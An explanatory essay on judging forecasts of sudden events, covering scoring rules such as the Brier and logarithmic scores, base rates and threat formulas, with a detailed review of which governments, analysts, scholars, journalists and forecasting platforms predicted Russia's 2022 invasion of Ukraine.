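# Which experts foresaw sudden wars, pandemics, crashes and AI jumps, and why

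## What does it mean to have called a sudden event?

A sudden event departs sharply from the recent trend or status quo within days to months. Examples include Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and the financial crash of 2008. In artificial intelligence (AI), the equivalent is a capability jump, a rise in what AI systems can do that is much larger than expected from the earlier trend. Several professions try to warn governments and investors of such events.

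Experts often disagree about whether a sudden event is coming. In January 2022, informed people gave opposite forecasts about the same Russian troops near Ukraine. *Beyond the binary* (Ikani, 2025) recounts that US officials warned of an invasion while the French and German governments remained unconvinced. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviewed published expert forecasts and found that most of the experts thought a full-scale attack was unlikely. One possible explanation is that people who track what an actor or system can do forecast better than people who reason about what an actor would want to do. Testing this requires some agreement on what a person who "called" an event got right, and on how to tell a good forecast from a lucky one.

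An event can meet the definition of abrupt even if somebody saw it coming and its causes are old. Scholars of intelligence use a related term, strategic surprise, which Ikani defines as a significant, unforeseen event that disrupts the status quo. Ikani includes the 2022 invasion as an example, but with the qualification that it surprised "some actors". Drawing on 30 years as a strategic warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, Grabo observed in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that very few crises erupt without earlier hints, which may come weeks, months or even years ahead.

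### Four parts of a correct call

A forecaster can be right or wrong about whether an event will happen, when, how large it will be and what will follow from it. People who say that someone "predicted the war" rarely specify which of these they mean.

Grabo explains why the timing of a military attack is harder to predict than it looks. Troops may finish their visible deployment well before their supplies arrive, so a warning of imminent attack comes too early. Bad weather, late units or an offer of mediation can then delay the operation for weeks. Hitler repeatedly postponed his attack on Western Europe in the first months of the Second World War, often at the last minute. Some of the warnings that reached the Dutch came from an informant inside German military intelligence and were correct on the day he gave them. Each date that passed without an attack made the next warning less credible,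 and neither the French nor the Dutch had alerted their forces when the Germans attacked on 10 May 1940. If those warnings were scored only by their dates, the informant would be marked wrong repeatedly, even though he was right that Germany would attack.

A correct forecast can also come too late. Intelligence services distinguish tactical warning, which comes when forces are already moving or can't be called back, from strategic warning, which comes early enough for leaders to act.

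The size of the predicted event matters because sudden events usually have smaller versions. Russia had been conducting military operations on Ukrainian territory since 2014, so a forecast in late 2021 that "Russia will use force against Ukraine" could have been right even if nothing changed. The open question was whether a large force would enter territory that Russia did not already hold. Likewise, expecting a recession in 2008 was different from expecting large banks to fail, and expecting an outbreak in one Chinese city was different from expecting a pandemic.

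A forecaster can be right about an event's consequences but wrong about whether it will happen. Driedger and Polianskii found this pattern in forecasts that Russia would not invade Ukraine. The forecasters correctly expected that an attack would do Russia enormous harm, and took this as a reason to think Russia would not attack.

### The forecasters and what each normally sees

Military analysts specialise in the equipment, positions and operations of armed forces. According to Grabo, they ask fairly concrete questions, such as whether the adversary is mobilising, whether units have left their home stations for forward positions, whether the army is requisitioning civilian transport, and how long it will be until the forces are ready. People outside governments can now answer many of these questions with satellite imagery, though a count of tanks is a poor measure of how well an army will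 fight.

Regional experts know the politics, language and society of a country or area. They see speeches, factions, public opinion and a leader's past conduct. This material is harder to use for warning. As Grabo points out, political developments are hard to count. Few political steps are strictly necessary before an attack, and a government can fake a diplomatic gesture far more easily than an army. Grabo still regarded the political context as the crucial factor in an adversary's intention, so her argument is not a reason to ignore the people who study it.

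Intelligence services have some of what both groups have, plus intercepted communications and, in the best case, a source close to the leadership. Without such a source, their analysts have to infer the adversary's decisions from outside, like everyone else. Journalists know what officials and people on the spot are willing to tell them, which sometimes includes secret information. Subject specialists study the process itself, using data such as case counts for epidemiologists, bank balance sheets for economists and test results for AI researchers.

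An aggregator is any method that pools many forecasts into one number, such as a forecasting platform, prediction market or expert survey. Participants mostly have public information and can often see each other's estimates. Some are superforecasters, people selected for their top records in forecasting tournaments, originally those run by the Good Judgment Project, a research programme.

Driedger and Polianskii sorted their writers into scholars of conflict and deterrence, policy experts on war and military affairs, and specialists on Russia and Eastern Europe, and let one person belong to more than one category. A retired general who reads Russian, for example, is both a military analyst and a regional expert. This overlap makes it harder to claim that one group predicted better than the other.

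### Capability, intent and Singer's formula

Capability evidence is any observation of what an actor or system can do, such as troop positions, infection growth, debt levels or test scores. Intent reasoning infers what an actor will do from its goals, its character and what it stands to gain or lose. Driedger and Polianskii call this reasoning utility-based when it assumes that a leader weighs expected gains against expected losses and chooses accordingly. A virus has no intentions, so intent reasoning applies less to pandemics, although forecasters still have to guess what governments will do.

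Defence analysts have long combined the two in a formula. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer:

Threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Perceived threat is capability multiplied by intent, so it is zero if either is zero. France does not fear Britain's nuclear weapons because it sees no intent to use them against France, and a sworn enemy without weapons is not seen as a threat either. Singer focused on capability and proposed that states transfer their weapons to the custody of the United Nations. Greenhough remarks that the Cold War threat disappeared because the hostile intent ended when the Soviet Union fell.

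When one term is close to zero, even a large change in the other barely changes the perceived threat. Suppose both terms are on a scale from 0 to 1, and an analyst who thinks a leader would be foolish to attack sets intent at 0.05. If the leader's forces go from half ready (0.5) to fully ready (1.0), the analyst's perceived threat rises only from 0.025 to 0.05. For a colleague who sets intent at 0.6, it rises from 0.30 to 0.60 on the same satellite photographs, even though neither of them has misread the photographs.

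Likewise, an analyst who believes an army is not capable of invading will discount even an open declaration that an invasion is coming.

One weakness of the formula is that it keeps the two estimates separate, although some observations bear on both. Preparation evidence is the part of capability evidence that concerns costly steps that make little sense unless the act is planned, such as moving blood supplies to a border. It shows what an army can do and something about what its leaders have decided. Grabo argued similarly that states do not normally undertake sudden, massive and disruptive military preparations during high tension unless they intend to use force. She thought the level of preparedness was usually a more important gauge of intentions in a crisis than in quiet times.

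Bayes's theorem, which Grabo describes as an aid to warning analysts, shows how a conclusion depends on the analyst's starting estimate as well as the evidence. The analyst starts with the odds that an attack is planned and multiplies them by how many times likelier each new observation is if an attack is planned than if it is a bluff. In an invented example, an analyst starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If massed troops are twice as likely under a plan, the odds become 2 to 9, or 18%. If blood supplies at the border are then ten times as likely under a plan, the odds become 20 to 9, or 69%. With the same evidence, an analyst who started at 1% reaches only 17%, and one who started at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

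None of this shows that watching capabilities works better in practice. Armies also mass for exercises and to frighten people, so an observer who treats every deployment as a sign of attack will often be wrong.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

A warning followed by the event is a hit, an event without a warning is a miss, and a warning without an event is a false alarm. Hits alone are weak evidence of foresight, because a commentator who warns of a crash every month will have warned of every crash.

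How many false alarms are reasonable depends on the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen in comparable situations. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 border crises end in invasion, a base rate of 2%. An analyst warns before 18 of the 20, and also warns, wrongly, in one in ten of the other 980. That makes 18 hits and 98 false alarms. Fewer than one warning in six comes true, and yet this analyst misses almost nothing and is right about nine peaceful crises in ten. (What counts as a "comparable situation" is itself a judgment, and people with different views of a crisis will often pick different comparisons.)

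Ikani notes that successful warnings often look false afterwards, because they can give a government time to deter an attack or contain an outbreak. Still, Grabo rejected the idea that warning analysts should always present the worst case, because they would soon lose all credibility.

### Scoring a probability

Sorting forecasts into hits and misses discards information when the forecaster gave a probability. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, uses more of that information. *Proper Scoring Rules*, a set of teaching notes, explains that if a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow on many days, it snows on 90% of them. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau tabulated 85 rain forecasts. It rained only half the time when the forecast chance was 80% or more. Rain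 was more frequent when the forecast chance was higher, so the forecaster had some skill but was overconfident.

Calibration is not enough either, because someone who announces the base rate every day will be well calibrated but no help to anyone. Brier therefore proposed a score that depends both on calibration and on how well the forecaster separates rainy days from dry ones. The usual modern version, explained in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all the questions, so lower scores are better. Brier's original version added the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave exactly double the modern score.

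His worked example had ten forecasts, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecaster scored 0.095 on the modern scale. Saying "30%" every time would have scored 0.21, the best anyone could have done without day-to-day skill. Comparing against such a baseline is essential for rare events, because if something happens in 2% of cases, a person who always answers "0%" gets an average score of 0.02, which looks excellent but reflects no foresight.

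The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open scores its participants with the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The table gives both as penalties, so lower is better, and the logarithmic score is the negative of the natural logarithm.

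| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 1.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most clearly at extreme probabilities. Someone who gave 0.1% to an event that happens has nearly the same Brier score as someone who gave 1%, but a much worse logarithmic score (6.91 against 4.61). A forecast of zero for that event scores 1 on the Brier scale and infinity on the logarithmic scale. Many people come close to ruling out abrupt events, so the choice of score can change how forecasters rank.

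Both scores are "strictly proper", which in the definition of Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting her actual belief and by no other report. For the Brier score the proof is short. If the real chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

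The forecaster cannot change *q*(1 − *q*), which comes from the event's uncertainty. The remaining part is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

### Why one event settles so little

A 40% forecast for an event that then happens was not necessarily a bad forecast, even though its Brier score is nine times worse than that of an 80% forecast (0.36 versus 0.04).

A 40% forecast may have been exactly right even though the event happened, since events with a real chance of 40% happen two times in five. Over ten such situations, four of them ending in the event, a forecaster who always says 40% gets an average Brier score of 0.24, while one who always says 80% gets 0.40 (lower is better). This difference is hidden when we see only one case, and see it because the event happened. The single event is still weak evidence for the higher estimate. It was twice as likely if the real chance was 80% as if it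 was 40%, so it shifts the odds between the two estimates by a factor of two towards 80%. One comparable crisis that ended quietly would shift them by a factor of three towards 40%.

A single event is stronger evidence against forecasters who were very confident it wouldn't happen. After one invasion, we can't confidently rank a forecaster who gave it a 40% chance below one who gave it 80%, because the invasion was only twice as likely if the chance was 80%. But it counts heavily against a forecaster who gave it 1%, because it was forty times as likely if the chance was 40%.

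A warning can be useful even if it puts the chance of an event at 50% or less. Grabo thought the US would probably have acted to disperse its fleet if, in early December 1941, it had seen even a 10% chance of a Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Which forecasts count as evidence

Most forecasts of wars and crashes did not include a numerical probability. Driedger and Polianskii ask that a forecast be falsifiable and possible to score, and they accept informal wording such as "more likely than not" as well as percentages. That is reasonable, but people interpret such wording differently. Grabo reports that "probably" and "possibly" convey quite different likelihoods even to people who have spent a long time discussing the evidence together, and mentions one attempt to define "probable" as 60 to 90%. If the event happens, a 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16 and a 90% forecast gets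 0.01, where lower is better.

A forecast counts as evidence of foresight only if it was dated, public and specific. The date shows that it came before the event. Publication prevents forecasters from choosing afterwards which of several private opinions to cite. A specific forecast names the event and indicates roughly how large it will be and when it will happen. "Tensions could escalate" doesn't count because it fits every outcome.

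Later recollections, even honest ones, are weak evidence that someone called an event. Grabo doubted that there had ever been a warning failure in which nobody was right. If so, a search after the event will nearly always find someone who predicted it, but finding that person does little to help identify the next one. Intelligence services are hard to judge without relying on recollections because they seldom publish their forecasts. A declassified memorandum with its original date is better evidence than a memoir, but officials chose which memoranda to release.

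To test the capability explanation, forecasters must record both their answers and their reasons beforehand, since people can be right for the wrong reasons. The questions must also be comparable, because an average Brier score of 0.10 on easy questions may reflect less skill than 0.20 on hard ones. No single study has scored military analysts, regional experts, journalists, intelligence services, subject specialists and aggregators on the same questions.

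## Who expected Russia to invade Ukraine in 2022?

Russia invaded Ukraine from the north, east and south on 24 February 2022. Many of those who had warned of the danger did not predict an attack on that scale. Some predicted new fighting in the Donbas, the eastern region that Russian-backed separatists partly controlled. Others told governments to take the danger seriously but never said an invasion was likely.

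The date of a forecast matters as much as its wording, because the public evidence grew over about four months. Newspapers reported unusual Russian troop movements in late October 2021 and a suspected invasion plan in early December. On 17 December Russia published draft treaties whose demands included an end to the expansion of NATO, the Western military alliance. By mid-January more than 100,000 Russian troops were near the border. Someone who said on 22 February that Russia would invade had far more evidence than someone who said so in November.

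### Governments and intelligence services

The US government warned Kyiv about Vladimir Putin's plans for four months before the invasion, according to the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Vyshnevskyi in *Попередження, які не спрацювали* ("Warnings That Did Not Work", 2026). On 19 January 2022, President Joe Biden told a news conference that he now expected Putin to order an invasion, as Foreign Policy's *Will Russia invade Ukraine?* (2022) reported the next day.

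A week later, the website Russia Matters wrote in *Parsing the Evidence* (2022) that the British seemed fairly sure Putin was not bluffing, the French and Germans seemed to think he was, and Kyiv was playing down the threat of an imminent attack. Wendy Sherman, the second-ranking US diplomat, came close on the timing. She suggested on 26 January that Russia might wait until the second half of February to avoid overshadowing the Beijing Winter Olympics, which ended on 20 February.

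Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, warned later than other Western services about Russia's capability and seemed less confident about Putin's intention, Michaels (2024) judges in *Caught off guard?*, a study of how people in Germany warned of the war. She reports that the BND's chief, Bruno Kahl, said afterwards that his service had been confident of a large-scale invasion two weeks ahead. On 16 February, however, the service told a parliamentary committee that Russia was ready to attack at any time but had not yet given the order. Kahl arrived in Kyiv for talks on the evening of 23 February and reportedly had to escape by road, a 40-hour drive. French analysts, Michaels adds, seemed to assume until the end that Putin was bluffing.

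Other governments had doubts too. According to the online security journal War on the Rocks, Turkish leaders called talk of an invasion unrealistic. Josep Borrell, the European Union's foreign policy chief, later admitted, "We did not believe that the war was coming."

It is harder to tell whether Ukraine's government expected the invasion. Its defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said three days beforehand that an attack was not imminent. But a threatened government has reasons to sound calm whatever it believes, since panic drives people and money out of the country. The government's actions are better evidence than its public statements, and according to Vyshnevskyi, it did not prepare for an attack from Belarus, the route Russian troops then took towards Kyiv.

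The American and British warnings were public, dated and specific about the size of the attack, so they count as hits. They are weaker evidence of how reliable the two countries' intelligence services usually are, because officials chose what to release and gave no probabilities, and outsiders cannot count the secret warnings that proved wrong.

### Military analysts

Michael Kofman, a specialist in the Russian armed forces, warned of a Russian attack three months before the invasion. On 22 November 2021, he and Kimmage wrote in *Russia Won't Let Ukraine Go Without a Fight* that Russia might attack as early as that winter and "may not be bluffing", but they did not say how likely an attack was. On 24 January 2022, Kofman opened *Putin's Wager in Russia's Standoff with the West* by saying that a large war in Europe was likely in the coming weeks.

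Kofman expected the war to begin with artillery, missiles and air strikes, followed by ground attacks from Belarus, Russia, the Donbas and Crimea. He thought Russia might encircle Kyiv and try to install a friendly government. He estimated that Russia had about 65 to 70 battalion tactical groups near Ukraine, each with roughly 800 soldiers and its own artillery and air defence. He wrote that Russia was not yet in position for the largest operation but could be within weeks. Russia attacked a month later from the four directions he had named. Kofman put no percentage on his forecast, and according to Russia Matters, he tweeted within a day of publication that he debated parts of the argument with himself daily.

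On 18 January, Rob Lee, a former US Marine officer studying for a doctorate in war studies, published *Moscow's Compellence Strategy* (Lee 2022), in which he saw "a significant risk of a Russian military escalation" and thought an aggressive option more likely than limited strikes. Russia Matters listed him among those who thought a large-scale invasion likely, but he was a little more guarded in the paper. The ground offensive he considered most likely would destroy Ukrainian units east of the Dnieper River, and the Russians might then withdraw after a week or two. He was right about the direction of the attack. In the spring of 2021 Russia had sent many of its reinforcements to Crimea, but this time, Lee noticed, a large share had gone to positions north of Ukraine, from which they could advance on Kyiv.

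Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a US think tank that tracks military operations, looked at the same deployments and reached the opposite conclusion. In the first report of ISW's *Forecast Series* (2022), dated 10 December 2021, they wrote that Putin was "very unlikely to launch an invasion of unoccupied Ukraine this winter". In the second, a day later, they conceded that the visible preparations were so clear that he might invade.

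On 27 January Kagan, Clark and colleagues updated ISW's forecast in *Putin's Likely Course of Action in Ukraine*. They still expected no "full mechanized invasion to conquer all of Ukraine" that winter. They predicted that Russian armour would move openly into the separatist-held Donbas by mid-February, perhaps with an air and missile campaign across the rest of the country. They thought the air campaign significantly more likely than an invasion to seize Kyiv and other large areas, so the forecast was wrong even if Russia never tried to conquer *all* of Ukraine. ISW had, however, correctly predicted an important step in the preparations, the deployment of Russian forces to Belarus.

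The blog Astral Codex Ten recounts that Edward Luttwak, a well-known writer on strategy, correctly argued that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily but wrongly concluded that Putin would therefore not try.

Military analysts disagreed about whether Russia would invade, and nobody has counted how many were on each side. Kofman and Lee are easy to remember because they were right, so they are a poor sample of military analysts as a whole.

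### What 378 scholars answered

A much larger sample comes from the Teaching, Research and International Policy (TRIP) project, based at the College of William & Mary in Virginia. For *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report*, Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues (2022) tried to contact all 4,798 international relations scholars in the United States. Between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, 760 answered at least one question, a response rate of about 16%. Roughly half got questions about Russia and Ukraine, and the rest about China and Taiwan.

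The Russia question was whether, in the next year, Russia would use military force against Ukrainian forces or in parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Of the 378 people who answered, 211 (56%) said yes, 76 (20%) said no and 91 (24%) did not know. Their average confidence in their answers was 6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

This wording covers much more than a full-scale invasion. Either an openly Russian artillery strike on Ukrainian troops or a small incursion beyond the Donbas would have made "yes" correct. So anyone who expected even a limited clash should have answered yes. The share who thought a full invasion more likely than not was therefore probably not much above 56%, and it could have been far lower.

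In the other half of the sample, only 11% thought China would use force against Taiwan in the next year, while 69% said it would not, so the scholars were not predicting war in every case. China did not attack, which means the most common answer was right on both questions.

Specialists on the region were only slightly more likely than other scholars to say yes. In *Poll*, published by the magazine Foreign Policy on 31 January, when 362 scholars had answered, Entringer Garcia Blanes, Powers and colleagues (2022) reported that 60% of experts on Russia or Eastern Europe said yes, against 58% of other respondents. *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reports that 36 of the regional experts said yes, 12 said no and 12 did not know.

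With 60 people, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so a two-point gap is not meaningful. The 58% also doesn't quite match the totals. Of all 362 respondents, 203 said yes, so 167 of the other 302 must have, which is 55%. The published comparison probably left out people who had not stated their specialism. Even a five-point gap would be well within the margin of error.

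The gap was wider between security specialists, 62% of whom said yes, and other scholars, 51% of whom did. This fits the idea that people who study armed forces and conflict were quicker to expect fighting. But the difference is modest, a skirmish could have been enough to make "yes" correct, and a specialist in international security may never have looked at a Russian troop deployment.

Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues also noticed that the scholars' answers hardly changed over the six weeks, while Russia was moving units from its far east to Belarus and US warnings were becoming more urgent. Either the scholars had already taken the build-up into account, or most of them were not following it closely.

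Other writers have since given the poll too much credit. In a discussion of the risk of a war over Taiwan, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a paper about the future of AI, assigns "high credibility" to polls of these scholars because they predicted the Ukraine conflict "by a 3:1 margin, months before it erupted". The ratio leaves out the quarter who did not know. The poll's earliest answers came only ten weeks before the invasion, and it closed 24 days before.

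### Two studies of experts, two verdicts

Michaels wanted to know whether the German government had lacked good warnings from outside experts. She reviewed publications from 1 November 2021 to 23 February 2022 by researchers at four German institutes and by four individual academics. SWP and DGAP are long-established foreign policy research centres, ZOiS studies Eastern Europe, and LibMod, in her description, leans more towards advocacy. Her searches found 220 items from the institutes and 105 from the academics, before she excluded irrelevant, paywalled, audio and video items.

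She concluded that the great majority of the warnings were accurate, convincing and timely. On 15 November, Carlo Masala, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, already considered an invasion likely. Gustav Gressel wrote for LibMod on 21 December that Russia should be able to launch a large-scale invasion in January or February. Liana Fix wrote with Kimmage on 11 January that a major war was more likely than a minor one.

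Some of the experts in her sample expected much less. On 16 December Dumitru Minzarari of SWP argued that Russia would attack unless it got its way, but rated the risk of a large-scale conventional invasion as very small. Igor Mitchnik, writing for LibMod on 2 February, predicted small to medium-sized "hybrid" attacks combining shelling, sabotage and disinformation. Margarete Klein of SWP changed her mind as evidence arrived. On 25 January she thought an open invasion of the Donbas most likely, but by 16 February she considered a wider invasion likely and imminent.

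Michaels's later interviews complicate her result. Many of the experts she spoke to had publicly warned of an invasion, but most of them still thought, or hoped, until the end that it would do Russia too much harm and would not happen.

Her verdict is hard to reconcile with the forecasts that Driedger and Polianskii reviewed in *Utility-based predictions of military escalation*, most of which predicted that Russia would not invade. Michaels points out that their review drew on selected English-language texts and did not look at the German debate. A third review, *Political Analysis or Fortune-Telling by Crystal-Ball?* (2022), tabulated nine assessments from 2021 by Western think tanks and analysts. It classed two as finding an invasion likely or relatively likely, five as finding it unlikely, and two as finding it possible later.

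Language and country probably explain part of the disagreement, but the studies also counted different things. Michaels defines a warning as a claim about future harm, while Driedger and Polianskii asked whether a writer expected the invasion to happen. Suppose that, of 100 experts, 30 think an invasion is likely, 50 call it a serious danger that probably won't happen, and 20 dismiss it. 80 experts got it right if warnings count, but only 30 did if the standard is a forecast above 50%.

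The same expert can be rated differently depending on which of his articles a researcher picked. Gressel is one of the successful warners in Michaels's study, but the think-tank review lists him among those who thought an invasion unlikely in the short term. The review lists Samuel Charap of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, as seeing an invasion as possible in the medium term, based on a passage about how Russia was organising its army. A reader of Marginal Revolution credits him with getting it right by the autumn of 2021.

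Michaels's findings also depend on whom she chose to study. She looked for academics who had deep knowledge, contributed prominently to public debate and left a written record. She left out Johannes Varwick, a professor who took a more conciliatory line towards Russia, among others, because he had commented mostly on air. She says that she did not exclude anyone for reaching a different conclusion, and there is no reason to doubt it. But her sample shows only that good warnings were available in Germany, not what a typical German expert believed. None of these reviews can measure false alarms, since each covers one crisis that ended in war.

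Specialists on Russia's past interventions were divided as well. In January, the website Russia Matters compared four analyses. Its editors thought the findings of a RAND report by Charap and others, on 25 Russian interventions since 1991, pointed towards an invasion. Lee's analysis pointed the same way. But Simon Saradzhyan, who had studied seven occasions when Putin had to decide whether to send troops, had written in November that not all of the conditions for an intervention were yet in place. Eugene Chausovsky reached a similar conclusion in late December. The political commentator Ian Bremmer also told viewers not to expect a full-on invasion, although he too thought Putin wasn't bluffing.

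After the war began, Timofeev wrote that most experts in Russia and abroad had thought a full-scale operation extremely unlikely (*Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen*, 2022). That is one person's recollection, but it agrees with the published English-language forecasts.

### Journalists

Reporters at the Washington Post were among the first to describe the scale of the new build-up, in late October 2021. Michaels notes that they used social media posts, commercial satellite images, anonymous US officials and outside experts. On 3 December, the Post's Shane Harris and Paul Sonne, citing US intelligence, reported that Russia was planning an offensive with as many as 175,000 troops.

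The Marginal Revolution post says the regional specialists in the TRIP poll were "well behind the understanding of two Washington Post reporters". That is a fair criticism of how closely the specialists were following the news, since they could all have read the reporters' article before answering. It is less fair as a comparison of forecasting skill, because Harris and Sonne were reporting what intelligence officials had concluded, though they took trouble to check and illustrate it. If the forecast was good, most of the credit belongs to the officials who made it.

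Journalists mainly reported evidence rather than making forecasts. According to War on the Rocks, the Dutch newspaper Trouw called a large-scale invasion improbable, and the Moscow Times reported that experts thought one unlikely. The Moscow Times may have described expert opinion accurately, but it left its readers with the wrong expectation, unlike the Post, whose reporters had relied on different people.

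A few journalists did take a clear position. Michael Tracey, an American, spent weeks attacking official predictions of an "imminent" invasion, then publicly admitted that they had come true. Astral Codex Ten quotes him explaining that he had given too much weight to Ukrainian officials, who were themselves complaining of American alarmism. Michaels did a quick search and found many warnings by journalists in German newspapers, but she did not analyse them.

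The think-tank review used a cruder measure, the number of articles in 2021 that mentioned Russia, Ukraine and war. It found 662 in US media and 164 in British media, with peaks in April, June and from late November. It treats this coverage as a marker of the approaching invasion. But the April peak accompanied a build-up that ended without an invasion, so by that measure the press also raised a false alarm. No study has scored journalists' own predictions of this war.

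### Forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms did publish probabilities. Metaculus, where members forecast for points instead of money, asked whether Russia would invade new Ukrainian territory during 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the community's forecast as 35% on 12 December, 52% on 18 January, 65% on 12 February, 75% on 19 February and 89% on 22 February. By mid-January, the community thought an invasion slightly more likely than not, while ISW and many other experts did not.

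The Metaculus forecast of an invasion fell at least twice in the weeks before the war, although Metaculus calls it a "steadily increasing forecast". Astral Codex Ten gives 44% for 31 January, down from 52% two weeks earlier. On 16 February the forecast was 60%, down from 65% on the 12th. It was therefore close to even odds for much of the final month, and most of the rise came in the last week.

Metaculus also produced a second forecast that gave more weight to members with better records. Around 18 February it was 65%, while the ordinary community median was 79%. The weighted forecast was less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.12 against 0.04 (lower is better), but one question is far too little to judge the method.

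The archived question *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2021), from the largely US government-funded platform INFER, required at least 50,000 Russian troops to enter Ukraine under the Russian flag. It counted the separatist-held part of the Donbas as Ukraine, but not Crimea. The question was stricter than the Metaculus one about troop numbers, but less strict about territory. If 50,000 soldiers had entered the separatist areas and stopped there, INFER would have recorded an invasion, even though the ISW analysts who expected such a move did not call it one. The question drew 174 forecasters, and the final forecast was an 89% chance of invasion. It resolved on 28 February, so that figure may include forecasts made after the attack started.

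In mid-February the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Mantic Monday*, compared forecasts of an invasion from several platforms, using charts by the forecaster Clay Graubard. The main platforms' forecasts ranged from about 48% to 60%, and he thought their different definitions of "invasion" could justify the spread. Smaller sites gave lower chances. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, the chance was 36% on 14 February and barely reached 50% before the invasion. Futuur had 47%, but also gave an 18% chance that Russia would invade Lithuania. Insight Prediction, a new site that claimed to have $93,000 invested, had 22%. Three better-known betting sites, PredictIt, Polymarket and Kalshi, had no market on the question.

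After the invasion, Alexander compared the forecasts again on Astral Codex Ten. He thought Metaculus had done better than Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters to answer questions for clients. He could not tell how much of the difference came from skill and how much from the questions, which differed in wording and end date. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance of invasion this year can, without contradiction, give 45% for the next few weeks, so a lower number on a question with an earlier end date is not necessarily a worse forecast. Good Judgment's forecast moved most in response to news, while INFER's rose slowly.

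### Individuals who gave a number

Graubard himself had one of the best records. In an April interview with 80,000 Hours (2022), he said he had put the chance of invasion at 62% around 1 January. He lowered it that month, when Russia and the United States held talks, then raised it to 88% by the start of February and to at least 99% on 20 or 21 February. Towards the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question. He was recalling these figures two months after the invasion, but he had been publishing forecasts on his website at the time.

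Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster who took part in the same interview, said he had not followed the crisis closely in January. When a colleague asked him about it on their podcast, he answered roughly that an invasion made no sense and so probably would not happen. Other writers with a following among forecasters also put the chance of an invasion below 50%. Astral Codex Ten records 40% from the journalist Matt Yglesias in January and 30% from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in February. Alexander says his own estimate on 31 January was between 40% and 50%.

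The political commentator Richard Hanania's forecasts are unusually easy to score, because on four dates he posted his forecast of whether Russia would invade by the end of 2022 next to the Metaculus median for the same question.

| Date in 2022 | Hanania | Metaculus | Brier score, Hanania | Brier score, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | 65% | 49% | 0.123 | 0.260 |
| 16 February | 78% | 60% | 0.048 | 0.160 |
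| 19 February | 90% | 76% | 0.010 | 0.058 |
| 21 February | 95% | 83% | 0.003 | 0.029 |
| Average | | | 0.046 | 0.127 |

Hanania beat the Metaculus crowd on all four dates, and his average penalty was a little over a third of theirs. However, all four rows concern the same invasion, so they shouldn't be counted as separate successes. Anyone who had added 15 percentage points to the Metaculus figure would also have beaten it on every date. If Russia had not invaded, Hanania's average penalty would have been 0.69 and Metaculus's 0.47. Assuming the real chance of invasion was the same on all four dates, his forecasts had the lower expected penalty only if that chance was above about 73%, and the invasion is only weak evidence that it was.

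Hanania's forecast was not independent of the other groups either. He says that three articles, including one by the military analyst Lee, persuaded him that something serious was coming. He also thought that satellite images and reports on the negotiations were better guides than a commentator's reputation. Lee's work thus helped a non-specialist forecast better than the crowd, and some of the Metaculus forecasters may have read it too.

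Alexander found many of the individuals he graded by asking readers to name people who had predicted the war or by looking for people with strong public opinions. That method finds striking successes and embarrassing failures but leaves out people who put the chance of war at 50% and said little else about it.

### The record by group

The table covers only whether Russia would invade. Its rows overlap because some people belong to several groups, and the numbers come from different questions.

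| Group | What they said beforehand | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US and British governments | Warned of a large invasion; Biden said publicly on 19 January that he expected one | Good: public, dated and specific, but without probabilities, and officials chose what to release |
| French, German and Ukrainian governments | Doubted it, in some cases until the last days | Fair: public statements may hide private beliefs, though Kyiv's lack of preparation fits its words |
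| Military analysts | Kofman: large war likely (24 January). Lee: significant risk of escalation (18 January). ISW: very unlikely (10 December), still no full invasion on 27 January | Good for each person, poor for the profession: dated texts with reasons, but only a few names |
| US international relations scholars | 56% yes, 20% no, 24% did not know (16 December to 31 January) | Fair: 378 answers to one fixed question, but a low response rate, and any new use of force counted |
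| Regional experts | 60% yes in the same poll; named specialists disagreed | Weak: 60 people, and the same broad question |
| Researchers writing in Germany | Mostly warned of an attack, some from November; a few expected only a limited one | Fair: Michaels searched systematically, but counted warnings of harm and chose prominent writers |
| Experts writing in English | Mostly called a full-scale invasion unlikely | Fair: published forecasts, but the result depends on which texts the researchers selected |
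| Journalists | The Washington Post reported the build-up and the suspected plan; other outlets reported experts' doubts | Weak as a test of forecasting: they mostly passed on other people's judgments |
| Forecasting platforms | Metaculus: 52% on 18 January, 89% on 22 February. Manifold: 36% on 14 February | Good numbers and dates, but different questions and only one event |
| Individual forecasters | Graubard: 88% at the start of February. Hanania: 65% on 2 February. Mowshowitz: 30% in February | Precise, but some figures are recollections, and people remember the successes |

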